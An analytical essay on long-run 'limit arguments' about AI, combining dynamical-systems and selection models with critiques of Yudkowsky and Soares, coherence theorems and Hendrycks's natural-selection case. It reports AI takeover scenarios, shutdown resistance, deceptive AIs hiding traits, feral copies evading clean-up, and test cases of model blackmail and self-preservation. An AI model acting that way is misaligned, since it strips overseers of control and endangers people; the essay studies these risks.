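# Long-run equilibrium and the transition in arguments about AI futures

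## What it means to argue from the long run

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) rest on a view of the long run. Companies compete, populations of AI systems change as people copy some designs and drop others, and intelligent agents think over what they value. Each of these processes could go on for a long time, and a limit argument infers what the future will be like from where one of them would end up if it continued long enough. Limit arguments have led some writers to expect that AIs will displace humans, and others to expect cooperation or kindness. A rival camp thinks that events during the arrival of advanced AI will fix the outcome before any of these processes gets near its end.

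Long-run arguments can reach very different conclusions. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from competition and argues that natural selection will act on AI systems because they differ from one another, new ones resemble the ones developers built on, and some designs spread faster than others. Selection tends to favour behaviour that spreads an agent's own kind at the expense of others, which Hendrycks calls selfishness whether or not the agent intends it. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish eventually. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have since given a similar warning about AI systems that evolve, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary.

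In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Petersen (2016) argues instead from how a superintelligence would reason. No one can write out a complex goal in full, so a superintelligence would have to work out the details by making its beliefs and aims cohere. Because software can copy and split itself, such an agent would find no sharp line between its own future goals and the goals of others, and an agent that seeks coherence across everyone's goals is already close to ethical. The argument leaves out agents with very simple goals, and Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. This is a weaker position than the general claim that any intelligent agent that reflects for long enough becomes benevolent.

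The two arguments have the same form. In both, a process pushes in one direction towards an endpoint. In one argument, selection favours whatever spreads and produces a population of selfish AIs, while in the other, reflection pushes towards coherence and produces a benevolent agent. Neither author says when the endpoint would be reached. Hendrycks expects AI generations to be very short, perhaps minutes where human ones take decades, but the length of a generation doesn't determine how many generations selfish AIs would need to become dominant.

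The missing date matters to anyone who has to act within a few decades. In *A Tract on Monetary Reform*, the economist Keynes (1923) made the best-known complaint about such reasoning: "In the long run we are all dead." Whether the complaint is fair in a given case depends on how quickly the process approaches its endpoint. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time, provides terms for describing that speed.

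### Attractors, basins and transients

If a lawn has two hollows with a low ridge between them, a ball released anywhere on it rolls downhill and comes to rest at the bottom of one hollow or the other.

The bottom of each hollow is an attractor, a state or pattern that a system approaches from a range of starting points. The definition includes patterns because some systems never come to rest, and instead settle into a repeating cycle or something more irregular. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system ends at that attractor. For the left-hand hollow, it is all the ground from which the ball rolls into that hollow. The *basin of attraction* entry in the Santa Fe Institute's glossary of complexity science compares such a basin to a drainage basin, where all the surface water flows to the lowest point.

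While the ball is still rolling, its motion is a transient, the behaviour of a system before it settles into its long-run pattern. Convergence time is how long the system takes to come within a stated distance of its attractor. The stated distance is necessary because in most mathematical models the system slows down as it gets close and never quite arrives. *Bounding the first exit from the basin*, a 2017 paper on the stability of dynamical systems, notes that an exact return to an attractor typically takes infinitely long, so anyone timing the return has to choose a criterion for it. The criterion might be coming within a centimetre of the bottom for the ball, or reaching 99% of one type for a population.

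A system can take a very long time to reach its endpoint, even when that endpoint is certain. *Transient phenomena in ecology*, by Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, also uses a ball on an uneven surface to illustrate this. If a hollow gradually becomes shallower until it disappears, the ball no longer has a resting place there, but if the ground is almost flat it stays near the old spot for a long time before rolling away. In the paper's example, an invader eventually wins out over a native species, but the native species can remain abundant for so long that an observer would conclude that the two will coexist indefinitely. Among the paper's field cases, vole populations in Europe kept to one pattern for about 60 generations, or 30 years, before switching to another. *Long-living transients in ecological models*, by Morozov, Feudel and colleagues (2025), says that some transients last hundreds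 of generations or more.

A transient is also hard to recognise while it is under way. According to *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, ecologists who call a state transient usually mean only that they have not yet found a steady state or other lasting pattern that would explain it.

Sometimes, though, the limit is a good guide to the near future. *Impulsive Fire Disturbance in a Savanna Model* compares how a model of grass and trees behaves after about 30 years, a period that matters to land managers, with how it behaves in the long run. For most settings of the model the two hardly differ, so Keynes's complaint would not apply to them. The exceptions are near the thresholds at which the long-run behaviour changes, where the system moves slowly.

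### Staying at an endpoint and getting there

Suppose the ball already lies at the bottom of the left-hand hollow. A small nudge moves it up the side, and it rolls back. This is asymptotic stability, which means that the system returns to the same state after a small disturbance. It is often easy to prove, but a limit argument also requires the system to reach the endpoint from where it is now.

*One-Locus Selection Models*, a set of UBC lecture notes on population genetics, defines an equilibrium as locally stable if the system converges to it from nearby starting positions, and globally stable if the system converges to it from every starting position. An argument about AI has to establish that the world's present state lies in the basin of the equilibrium it predicts, but it doesn't have to establish global stability, since the world has only one present state. Local stability is poor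 evidence that the present state lies in that basin. For example, a golf ball in the cup is very hard to dislodge, but the cup takes up a tiny part of the green, and most balls that roll across the green miss it.

*Local versus global stability in dynamical systems with consecutive Hopf-Bifurcations* (2023) presents a class of systems in which the basin is largest at exactly the point where the attractor loses its local stability, so basin size and local stability move in opposite directions. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) explains that large disturbances can also carry a system out of one basin and into another, which changes its long-run behaviour.

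Both opening arguments are open to this confusion. A world in which nearly all AIs are selfish and any lone altruist soon loses out to its competitors is asymptotically stable, but it does not follow that a world with a mixture of AIs, human owners and laws would ever turn into it. Likewise, a perfectly benevolent agent might notice and correct its own lapses, but that does not mean an agent that starts with other aims would reason its way to benevolence.

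A basin can also be defined with a time limit. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) introduces "basin-time", the part of a basin from which the system returns to the attractor within a set time. For a question about the next thirty years, the relevant set is the thirty-year basin-time, which may be much smaller than the whole basin.

### A two-type model of selection

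Selection is change in a population that occurs because some types spread or survive better than others. The simplest model has two types, and its convergence time can be calculated by hand.

Let the numbers of the two types be A and B, and let them grow exponentially at rates r_A and r_B per year. The selection advantage of the first type is the difference between the growth rates, s = r_A − r_B. If p is the first type's share of the population, its odds p/(1−p) are simply A/B, and therefore

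p(t)/(1−p(t)) = [p(0)/(1−p(0))] × e^(st).

The odds multiply by e^s every year. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* contains the same derivation for two competing lines of cells, and LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, an online textbook chapter, has the version for separate generations. Solving for time gives

t = (1/s) × ln[ p(t)(1−p(0)) / (p(0)(1−p(t))) ].

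A type that makes up 1% of the population has odds of 1/99. At 99%, its odds are 99, or 9,801 times as high. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.19, so the rise from 1% to 99% takes 9.19/s years. That is about 919 years with s = 0.01 and about 18 years with s = 0.5.

| Selection advantage s (per year) | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% | Share after 20 years, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
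| 0.01 | 460 | 919 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 46 | 92 | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 18 | 99.6% |

All three rows have the same attractor, a population made up entirely of the faster-growing type, and the same basin, every starting point that includes that type. Someone who knew only the limit could not tell the rows apart, even though they describe very different populations after twenty years.

The starting share also affects the timing, though less than s does. The logarithm of the odds rises at a constant rate. Barton (2016), in lecture notes on population genetics, points out that a favoured type that starts out very rare stays rare for most of its rise. A survey of the population would hardly find it for most of that rise. A type that starts at one in a million takes 37 years to reach 99% at s = 0.5 and about 1,840 years at s = 0.01, roughly twice as long as a type that starts at one in a hundred.

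It is easy to make mistakes with units in calculations like these. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, stresses that s is measured per unit of time, so a value per hour for bacteria is not comparable with a value per day for worms. Biologists often state the advantage per generation. UBC gives 924 generations for the rise from 1% to 99% with a 1% advantage, slightly more than 919 because growth there compounds once per generation instead of continuously. That takes about 23,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years, but only about two and a half years if it lasts one day. This is why Hendrycks's point about short AI generations matters, provided that the advantage per generation does not shrink as the generations get shorter.

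The formula also assumes that s is constant, and Chevin describes two ways it may vary. The advantage can depend on how crowded the population is. If both types can reach the same maximum number, s falls towards zero as the population fills up, and selection stalls with the slower type still present. The advantage can also depend on how common each type is. A type that does badly when rare and well when common will take over from some starting shares and die out from others, so the model has two basins instead of one.

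Dropping the further assumption that neither type turns into the other lets a single model cover both opening arguments. Suppose selfish AIs outgrow benevolent ones by s per year, while reflection converts selfish AIs into benevolent ones at a rate of m per year. The selfish share p then changes at the rate sp(1−p) − mp. If s is larger than m, p settles at 1 − m/s; otherwise it falls to zero. With s = 0.5 and m = 0.1, four-fifths of the population stays selfish. The selfish share would reach 100% under selection alone and zero under reflection alone, so neither limit is correct when both processes operate.

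### Two questions about the future

People use limit arguments to answer two questions that are easy to run together.

One question is what will happen during the AI transition, the period in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most economic, scientific and military work. This definition fits a transition of a few years or several decades. Hendrycks writes mainly about this period, since his subject is how competition will shape AI development in the coming decades. A limit argument can answer the question only if the process converges quickly relative to the length of the transition. In the two-type model, selection at s = 0.5 would run nearly to completion in a twenty-year transition, while at s = 0.01 its effect would be barely noticeable.

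The other question is what the world will be like centuries from now or later. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. One of his precedents is the rise of agriculture, which nobody chose but competitive pressure brought about anyway. Even a slow process matters on this timescale, because an advantage of 1% a year can become decisive in under a thousand years. But the process has to keep running all that time, and lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, could stop it early.

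The answer to one question can be optimistic while the answer to the other is pessimistic. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay by an independent writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that cooperation is the attractor for advanced AI, but that people may first use narrower systems to concentrate power and destroy one another. The essay is weak evidence for either claim, but the two claims are consistent. It is also possible that the transition is peaceful and competition then slowly erodes what people value. Hendrycks could be right about the next fifty years and Petersen about the next ten thousand, as long as what happens in the first fifty does not move the world into a different basin.

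## The view that endpoints are easier to predict than paths

Hendrycks and Petersen describe where a process ends without saying when it gets there or by what route. Sometimes that is a good way to make a prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, base a well-known case for AI catastrophe on this kind of prediction. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) separates "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls". The headlines about AI in ten years' time are a hard call, and so is the year in which anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They think the outcome is an easy call: if anyone builds one with methods at all like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

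They give two everyday examples. Nobody knows which numbers will come up in next week's lottery, but anyone can predict that a given ticket will lose. An ice cube dropped into a glass of hot water will melt, though nobody can work out where each water molecule will be in ten minutes. In such cases, they write, "we know where almost all paths lead". *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page in the book's online supplement, gives the general rule that an endpoint is predictable when almost all pathways share it.

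Much of the book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable that takes over the world. The supplement sketches three other ways such a story could start, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same ending each time. A breakthrough in long-term memory or in learning might produce a much more general kind of AI. Progress might stall for years until someone finds a better algorithm. Or AI might spread gradually through the economy without a breakthrough until, on an otherwise ordinary day, the world passes the point at which AIs acting together could cut humans out.

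### What has to be true of the system

The lottery and the ice cube are predictable for different reasons. In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, there are 13,983,816 possible tickets, and the machine makes every combination equally likely. The prediction depends on both facts. Someone who didn't know how the machine worked could not infer odds of one in 14 million from that ignorance.

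With the ice, the outcome depends on a few measurable quantities. Melting a 20-gram cube that is already at 0 °C takes about 6,700 joules. In 200 grams of water at 80 °C, the cube melts whatever the individual molecules do, because the water can supply that much heat by cooling 8 degrees. But 200 grams of water at 20 °C in an insulated flask can melt only about 50 grams of ice before the water cools to 0 °C, so if the flask holds 200 grams of ice, most of it stays frozen. Predicting whether the ice will all melt is easy only for someone who knows roughly how much ice and water there are and how warm the water is.

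Yudkowsky's older essay *Belief in Intelligence* has an example that is closer to AI. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn, and he could do so just as well if the friend lived in another part of town. He needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city. The prediction works because the friend steers towards the airport and finds another way after a wrong turn or a closed road, whereas nothing in a lottery machine corrects it towards a particular result.

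These examples show what the inference requires. The paths have to be weighted by likelihood, because a hundred describable routes to ruin could together have only a small chance of happening. The forecaster has to know the facts that decide the outcome, which for a superintelligence are mainly its goals and capabilities. The process also has to run to its end, since ice won't melt in the glass if someone takes it out first. In the terms of the previous section, the present state must lie in the basin of the predicted endpoint, and nothing must push it out on the way.

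The examples also involve a timescale. Yudkowsky points out that he wouldn't get into the car unless he was confident of arriving, and his flight leaves soon, so reaching the airport eventually would be no use to him. Yudkowsky and Soares say that dates are much harder to predict than endpoints, and cite Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that man would not fly for a thousand years and flew in 1903. They partly avoid the problem by counting time from when someone builds a superintelligence, so they don't need to know the year. But the disaster still has to follow before people or other AIs can prevent it.

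The historical examples of easy predictions given for this view are aircraft, nuclear weapons and Moon rockets, which people foresaw because physics allowed them. These predictions all succeeded, so they can't show how reliable such predictions are without a matching list of inventions that physics allowed but nobody built.

### Different goals, similar behaviour

Yudkowsky can predict where the drive will end because he knows where his friend wants to go. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect its preferences to be strange. The endpoint is therefore predictable only if almost any goal would lead to some of the same behaviour.

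In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected AI systems to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He also expected almost all of them to protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom later defended a similar view, the instrumental convergence thesis, that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost all final goals.

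Suppose, for example, that one AI wants to prove theorems and another wants to protect a forest. The first can't prove any more theorems if someone switches it off, and the second will stop protecting the forest if someone gives it a new goal. Both could do more with extra money and computers. Although their final goals have nothing in common, each has a reason to resist shutdown, keep its goal and gather resources. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence acting on such reasons would have little use for humans.

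Those reasons are stronger for some goals than for others. An agent that wants one theorem proved by Friday gains little from controlling a continent. Omohundro also allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their own utility functions.

"Almost all goals" also raises the problem of weighting again, since developers don't pick an AI's goals at random from all conceivable ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that training a chatbot to act friendly gives little evidence of what it wants, because many goals could produce friendly behaviour and most of them would turn out badly if a more capable AI pursued them hard. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that one could reason the same way about a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. Most conceivable motives for sharing cookies are not generous,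 but nobody suspects poison without specific evidence. The comparison is a good objection to treating all motives as equally likely. It is less reassuring about AI, because people have long experience of coworkers and none of machines far more capable than themselves.

### A money pump

Instrumental convergence concerns agents that pursue their goals consistently. Coherence arguments are meant to show why capable agents would become consistent.

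Suppose an agent owns painting A. It prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, and it will pay $1 for any swap it likes. A dealer offers C in exchange for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1. After three trades the agent has its original painting and $3 less. Repeating this cycle is called a money pump. If the agent starts with $300 and makes one trade a day, it has nothing left after 300 days. No utility function fits its preferences, because C would need a higher number than A, B than C, and A than B. An agent that gave the paintings the numbers 1, 2 and 3 would trade up to its favourite and stop.

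The painting owner has followed a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Proponents of coherence arguments generalise from cases like this to claim that an agent risks following dominated strategies unless it acts as an expected-utility maximiser, choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. They argue that advanced AIs will not throw away things they value, and so will come to act as expected-utility maximisers however they start out. One text in this tradition describes the supporting theorems with the phrase "All roads lead to Rome".

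The philosopher Elliott Thornley went through those theorems and found that none of them supports the general claim. As Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, explains, the most famous one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences over options that may involve chance. An agent's choices fit expected-utility maximisation exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

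- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third option.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

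The theorem does not address what happens to an agent that breaks an axiom. The Dutch book results do concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem covers dominated policies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro overlooked completeness.

Completeness matters because an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, it has a preferential gap, which no expected-utility maximiser has.

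In a money pump, this agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It may swap them for the album, since it doesn't prefer either. Then it may swap the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, which leaves it $1 poorer. But its preferences don't force it to make both trades. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent would keep the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer and its own later choices, the policy never requires it to act against its preferences and protects it from all money pumps of this kind.

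The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is odd. Shah proved a small theorem showing that an agent that puts a price on every switch between possible worlds can avoid money pumps only if its preferences aren't circular. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Shah agreed that no theorem meets Thornley's definition, and both accept that coherence theorems alone cannot show that AI is dangerous. Shah thinks there are plausible separate arguments for expecting goal-directed AI.

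So avoiding sure losses does not by itself bring every agent to the same endpoint. It rules out the painting owner but allows many other kinds of agent, including some with preferential gaps. Those agents are not necessarily safe. One that can't rank the egg against the album may still want more money and resist being switched off.

### A force of unknown strength

Shah had earlier made the more basic objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that twitches on the ground might have a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. If even that creature counts as coherent, knowing that an AI is coherent doesn't seem to help us predict its behaviour.

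Grace (2021) answers in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Coherence depends on what goes on inside an agent as well as on what an observer sees. Suppose an assistant bot signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 bought. An outsider could invent a utility function that favours this series of purchases. But if the bot just wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

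Grace describes three ways such pressure could act. The agent might reform itself, its makers might correct it or select better versions, or coherent agents might outcompete it. She expects the reformed agents to mostly resemble their earlier selves but waste less, which would make them more goal-directed.

Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure toward it is. Humans have been under this pressure for hundreds of thousands of years and still make inconsistent choices between gambles. She warns against reading too much into this, since computers have quickly done things that took humans ages to develop, and some apparent human inconsistency may have had social benefits. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) is similarly cautious and infers only a "non-zero pressure", and only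 for systems that are already somewhat goal-directed.

Knowing that a non-zero pressure pushes a system in some direction doesn't tell us how long the change will take. Suppose an agent's inconsistency shrinks at a constant rate k per year, so that a fraction e^(−kt) remains after t years. It falls to 1% after about 4.6/k years, which is under five years if k is 1 and about 4,600 years if k is 0.001. Coherence arguments support the claim that k is above zero, which is compatible with both figures and with far longer ones. If developers keep adding new inconsistencies at a rate c per year by retraining the agent, the inconsistency settles at c/k rather than zero.

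The size of k depends on circumstances that the theorems leave out. The painting owner loses $300 in 300 days only if a dealer turns up every day, and would lose little if one came once a century. The gym mistake costs at least $52 a year, which is 0.1% of the budget of a bot that manages $52,000 a year. If the waste slowed the growth of such bots by 0.1% a year relative to coherent rivals, the coherent bots in the previous section's two-type model would take about 9,200 years to rise from 1% to 99% of the population. Larger and more frequent mistakes would make this much faster. Whether selection among many AIs is fast enough to matter is a separate subject.

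### Evidence that the paths meet

Critics of the book have mostly attacked the idea that what happens before superintelligence makes no difference to the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that there is a gap between AIs too weak to kill everyone and AIs that would succeed if they tried, and that safety methods tested before the gap must work after it on the first attempt. They have compared this to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. In a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) says they don't make clear why the gap should be so sharp. Kraus also notes that the rest of the world changes little in the Sable story. The company does no real safety testing, there are no meaningful AI regulations, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out.

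Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage in which AIs, like Microsoft today, are hard to shut down but can't take over the world. This would give people time to notice problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the suggestion that progress might be slow with an analogy in which someone who enslaves baby dragons eventually gets roasted, however slowly the dragons grow up. The analogy works only if nothing that happens while the dragons grow can change what they want. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI is different in this respect, since developers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding faults and correcting them. But none of those models could have resisted correction, so this evidence can't establish what happens once models can resist it.

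The philosopher Will MacAskill's critical review of the book led to a related exchange. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, says that MIRI considers present safety work insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of this when future work might have help from highly capable AI and extra time bought by safety controls. He puts the risk of AI takeover between 1% and 40%. He also thinks that how an intelligence explosion (a burst of progress once AI takes over AI research) happens matters much more than when it happens. His best guess is three to five years' worth of progress in one year, with a 10–20% chance of something much larger. On that view, many paths are still open, and the speed of the explosion helps determine which one the world takes.

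Yudkowsky and Soares invite sceptics to write a detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically powerless or unrealistically easy to align, meaning to give the aims its makers intend. The exercise is useful, but a failed attempt may only show the limits of the writer's imagination. Yudkowsky and Soares's own alternative stories have a similar weakness, because they vary how AI progress happens but all require an AI with unintended aims that nobody manages to correct before it becomes powerful enough to win. Given those assumptions, the shared ending is unsurprising. A more demanding test would change the assumptions, for instance by supposing that developers correct an AI's aims early or that other AIs help to contain it, and then show why the world would still end up in the same place.

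The supplement lists incidents that Yudkowsky and Soares take as signs of alien drives. In tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and several companies' models chose to let a person die in order to preserve themselves. Outside tests, an update made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is recognisably human, and rare. For predicting an endpoint, though, whether the drives are alien matters less than whether they converge. The incidents do show unintended behaviour in models from different companies, so the problem is not confined to one way of building AI. To support a shared endpoint, the behaviour would also have to change in the same direction across models as they become more capable, and return after developers train it away.

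## The view that natural selection leads to AI takeover

If developers trained a dangerous behaviour out of their AI systems and it came back in each new generation at every company, some common pressure would have to be causing it. Natural selection could be that pressure. It requires only a population of AI systems in which the dangerous kinds spread faster than the rest, without a sudden jump to superintelligence or any assumption about a superintelligence's goals.

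### From competition to selfish AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known case for this view in 2023. He takes his three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and unequal spread) from the biologist Richard Lewontin, and none of them requires genes. In one of Hendrycks's examples, users left the web browser Internet Explorer for Google's Chrome, and Microsoft then built Internet Explorer's replacement, Edge, on Chrome's underlying technology.

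AI systems vary, partly because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. They resemble their predecessors because developers reuse architectures, training data and often the models themselves. Customers adopt some far more widely than others.

The selection pressure comes from competition between firms and between militaries. In Hendrycks's story, a company spends a year giving its AI detailed instructions for advertisements. The results are good, so the company checks them less, and then finds it more efficient to ask for a whole marketing campaign. Later it gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist these changes lose business to companies that adopt them.

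Hendrycks argues that such competition favours selfish AIs. An AI instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding AI can, and can also commit some profitable crimes. An AI that a business relies on for its daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. As AIs take over the design of new AIs, people lose influence over the next generation, and the systems least bound by their designers' intentions change fastest. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and describes the likely result as an ecosystem of competing AIs that people may struggle to control in the long run.

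Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly, as spreading one's own kind at others' expense, with or without intent. He says this often covers an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless. By that standard, the power loom was also selfish. Competition does spread labour-saving machines, but a takeover requires AIs that deceive people, resist shutdown or seek power, and the success of labour-saving machines is no evidence that competition favours those traits.

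The three conditions and the competition exist in today's AI industry. Hendrycks adds that, over time, designers have understood less and less about how their systems work. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that its designers could read. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models picked up abilities that their developers hadn't planned.

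The claims that selfish AIs will dominate and that people will lose control are about the long-run equilibrium. Hendrycks connects them to the present with the premise that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, strong enough to outweigh developers' safety measures. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this. Without the premise about natural selection, AIs could still end up docile even if everything he says about the present is true.

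### What decides the direction of selection

Hendrycks supports the three conditions with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) derives it as the sum of a selection term and a mutation term:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z).

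Here z is the trait, f is an individual's fitness (how many successors it leaves), f̄ is the average fitness, and z′ is the average trait among the individual's successors. The last average weights each parent by its number of successors.

Suppose that half of a population of AIs is selfish and the other half is obliging. If selfish AIs leave 11 successors each and obliging ones leave 10, the selfish share rises to 11/21, or 52.4%. If selfish AIs leave 9 instead, it falls to 47.4%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they don't determine whether the selfish share rises or falls.

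The mutation term also matters. Suppose selfish AIs leave 11 successors, but developers retrain one in ten of them to be obliging. The selfish share then falls to 47.1%, even though selection favours selfishness. The outcome depends on who or what decides how many successors each AI leaves, and on how much developers can change those successors.

### AI development as domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on the charge that he switches between two meanings of natural selection. They argue that he uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that selection acts on AIs, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

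Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as well as wolves do. But breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that test AI systems are domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 copied itself in the wild and competed with other language models.

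They also use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In standard Darwinian cases, small random changes pass from parent to offspring. AI developers instead make large deliberate changes, copy ideas from rival companies and have some foresight about the results.

Domesticated animals and AIs can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want, and most AI developers have reasons to weed out deceitful or domineering systems.

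An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide the traits they disliked. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. The first objection is not very strong. In biology, mutation produces a new trait and selection then spreads it. Training could likewise produce a slightly deceptive model by accident, and tests that failed to catch it could help it spread. The second objection is stronger, because developers would have repeated chances to notice the deception.

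Market competition can also produce results that no company intended. Boudry and Friederich accept this but deny that a ruthless market has to favour selfish AIs, and compare AI to nuclear energy and aviation. For example, competition between airlines hasn't made flying more dangerous, because passengers, insurers and regulators all punish crashes. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since a crash is obvious and a deceptive AI may look like a good product for a long time.

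Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AIs went feral, meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision as computer viruses do, and the copies varied, blind selection could begin. The AIs that survived could be as hard to switch off as Hendrycks fears.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the strongest recent version of the argument in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026). It centres on a similar distinction, between breeder and ecosystem scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect ecosystems to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple systems.

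Evidence for this view includes Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how parasites evolved that skipped part of the work of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. Hosts then evolved resistance, and parasites of the parasites followed. Ray hadn't programmed any of this. Tierra is good evidence that selfishness can evolve without intelligence once programs reproduce freely, but it isn't evidence that commercial AI is becoming such a world, because Tierra's programs didn't have to satisfy customers.

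Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeders can stay in control. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape human control. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets humans control what they breed.

Imperfect control also selects for AIs that evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 100,000 unauthorised copies of an AI are running and 100 of them are good at hiding. A clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, leaving 999 ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones, so the hidden share rises from 0.1% to 4.8%. If the survivors can multiply back to 100,000 without human help and a second clean-up works equally well, the share rises to 71%. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*,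 Müller and colleagues therefore want complete central human control over AI reproduction.

Proponents of this view expect AI evolution to be fast for two reasons besides short generations. First, AIs can inherit acquired traits. A blacksmith's children don't inherit strong arms, but developers can write what an AI has learned back into the model and copy it to every successor. Second, AIs might borrow traits, as bacteria do when they pick up a working resistance gene from another species instead of waiting for the right mutations. An AI that could write software might work out which function it needed to survive, then find existing code that provides it.

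Boudry and Friederich cite some of the same features, including large deliberate changes and borrowing between lineages, as reasons to think AI evolution is less Darwinian. Both sides can be right, because ready-made improvements speed up adaptation to whatever selection pressures are present. They would help a breeder get obedient AIs sooner and would also help feral AIs evade people sooner. How fast selection acts on AIs in practice is an empirical question.

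The April paper's claims are more cautious than its title suggests. Müller and colleagues consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, and according to *The Brighter Side of News*, they think no known agent could yet fully replicate itself.

### The exchange in PNAS

Müller and colleagues replied to the domestication argument in the same paper, arguing that no single breeder is in charge because anyone can download and modify an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published). Even if a company selects for docility, social media platforms may select for engagement and criminals for skill at attack.

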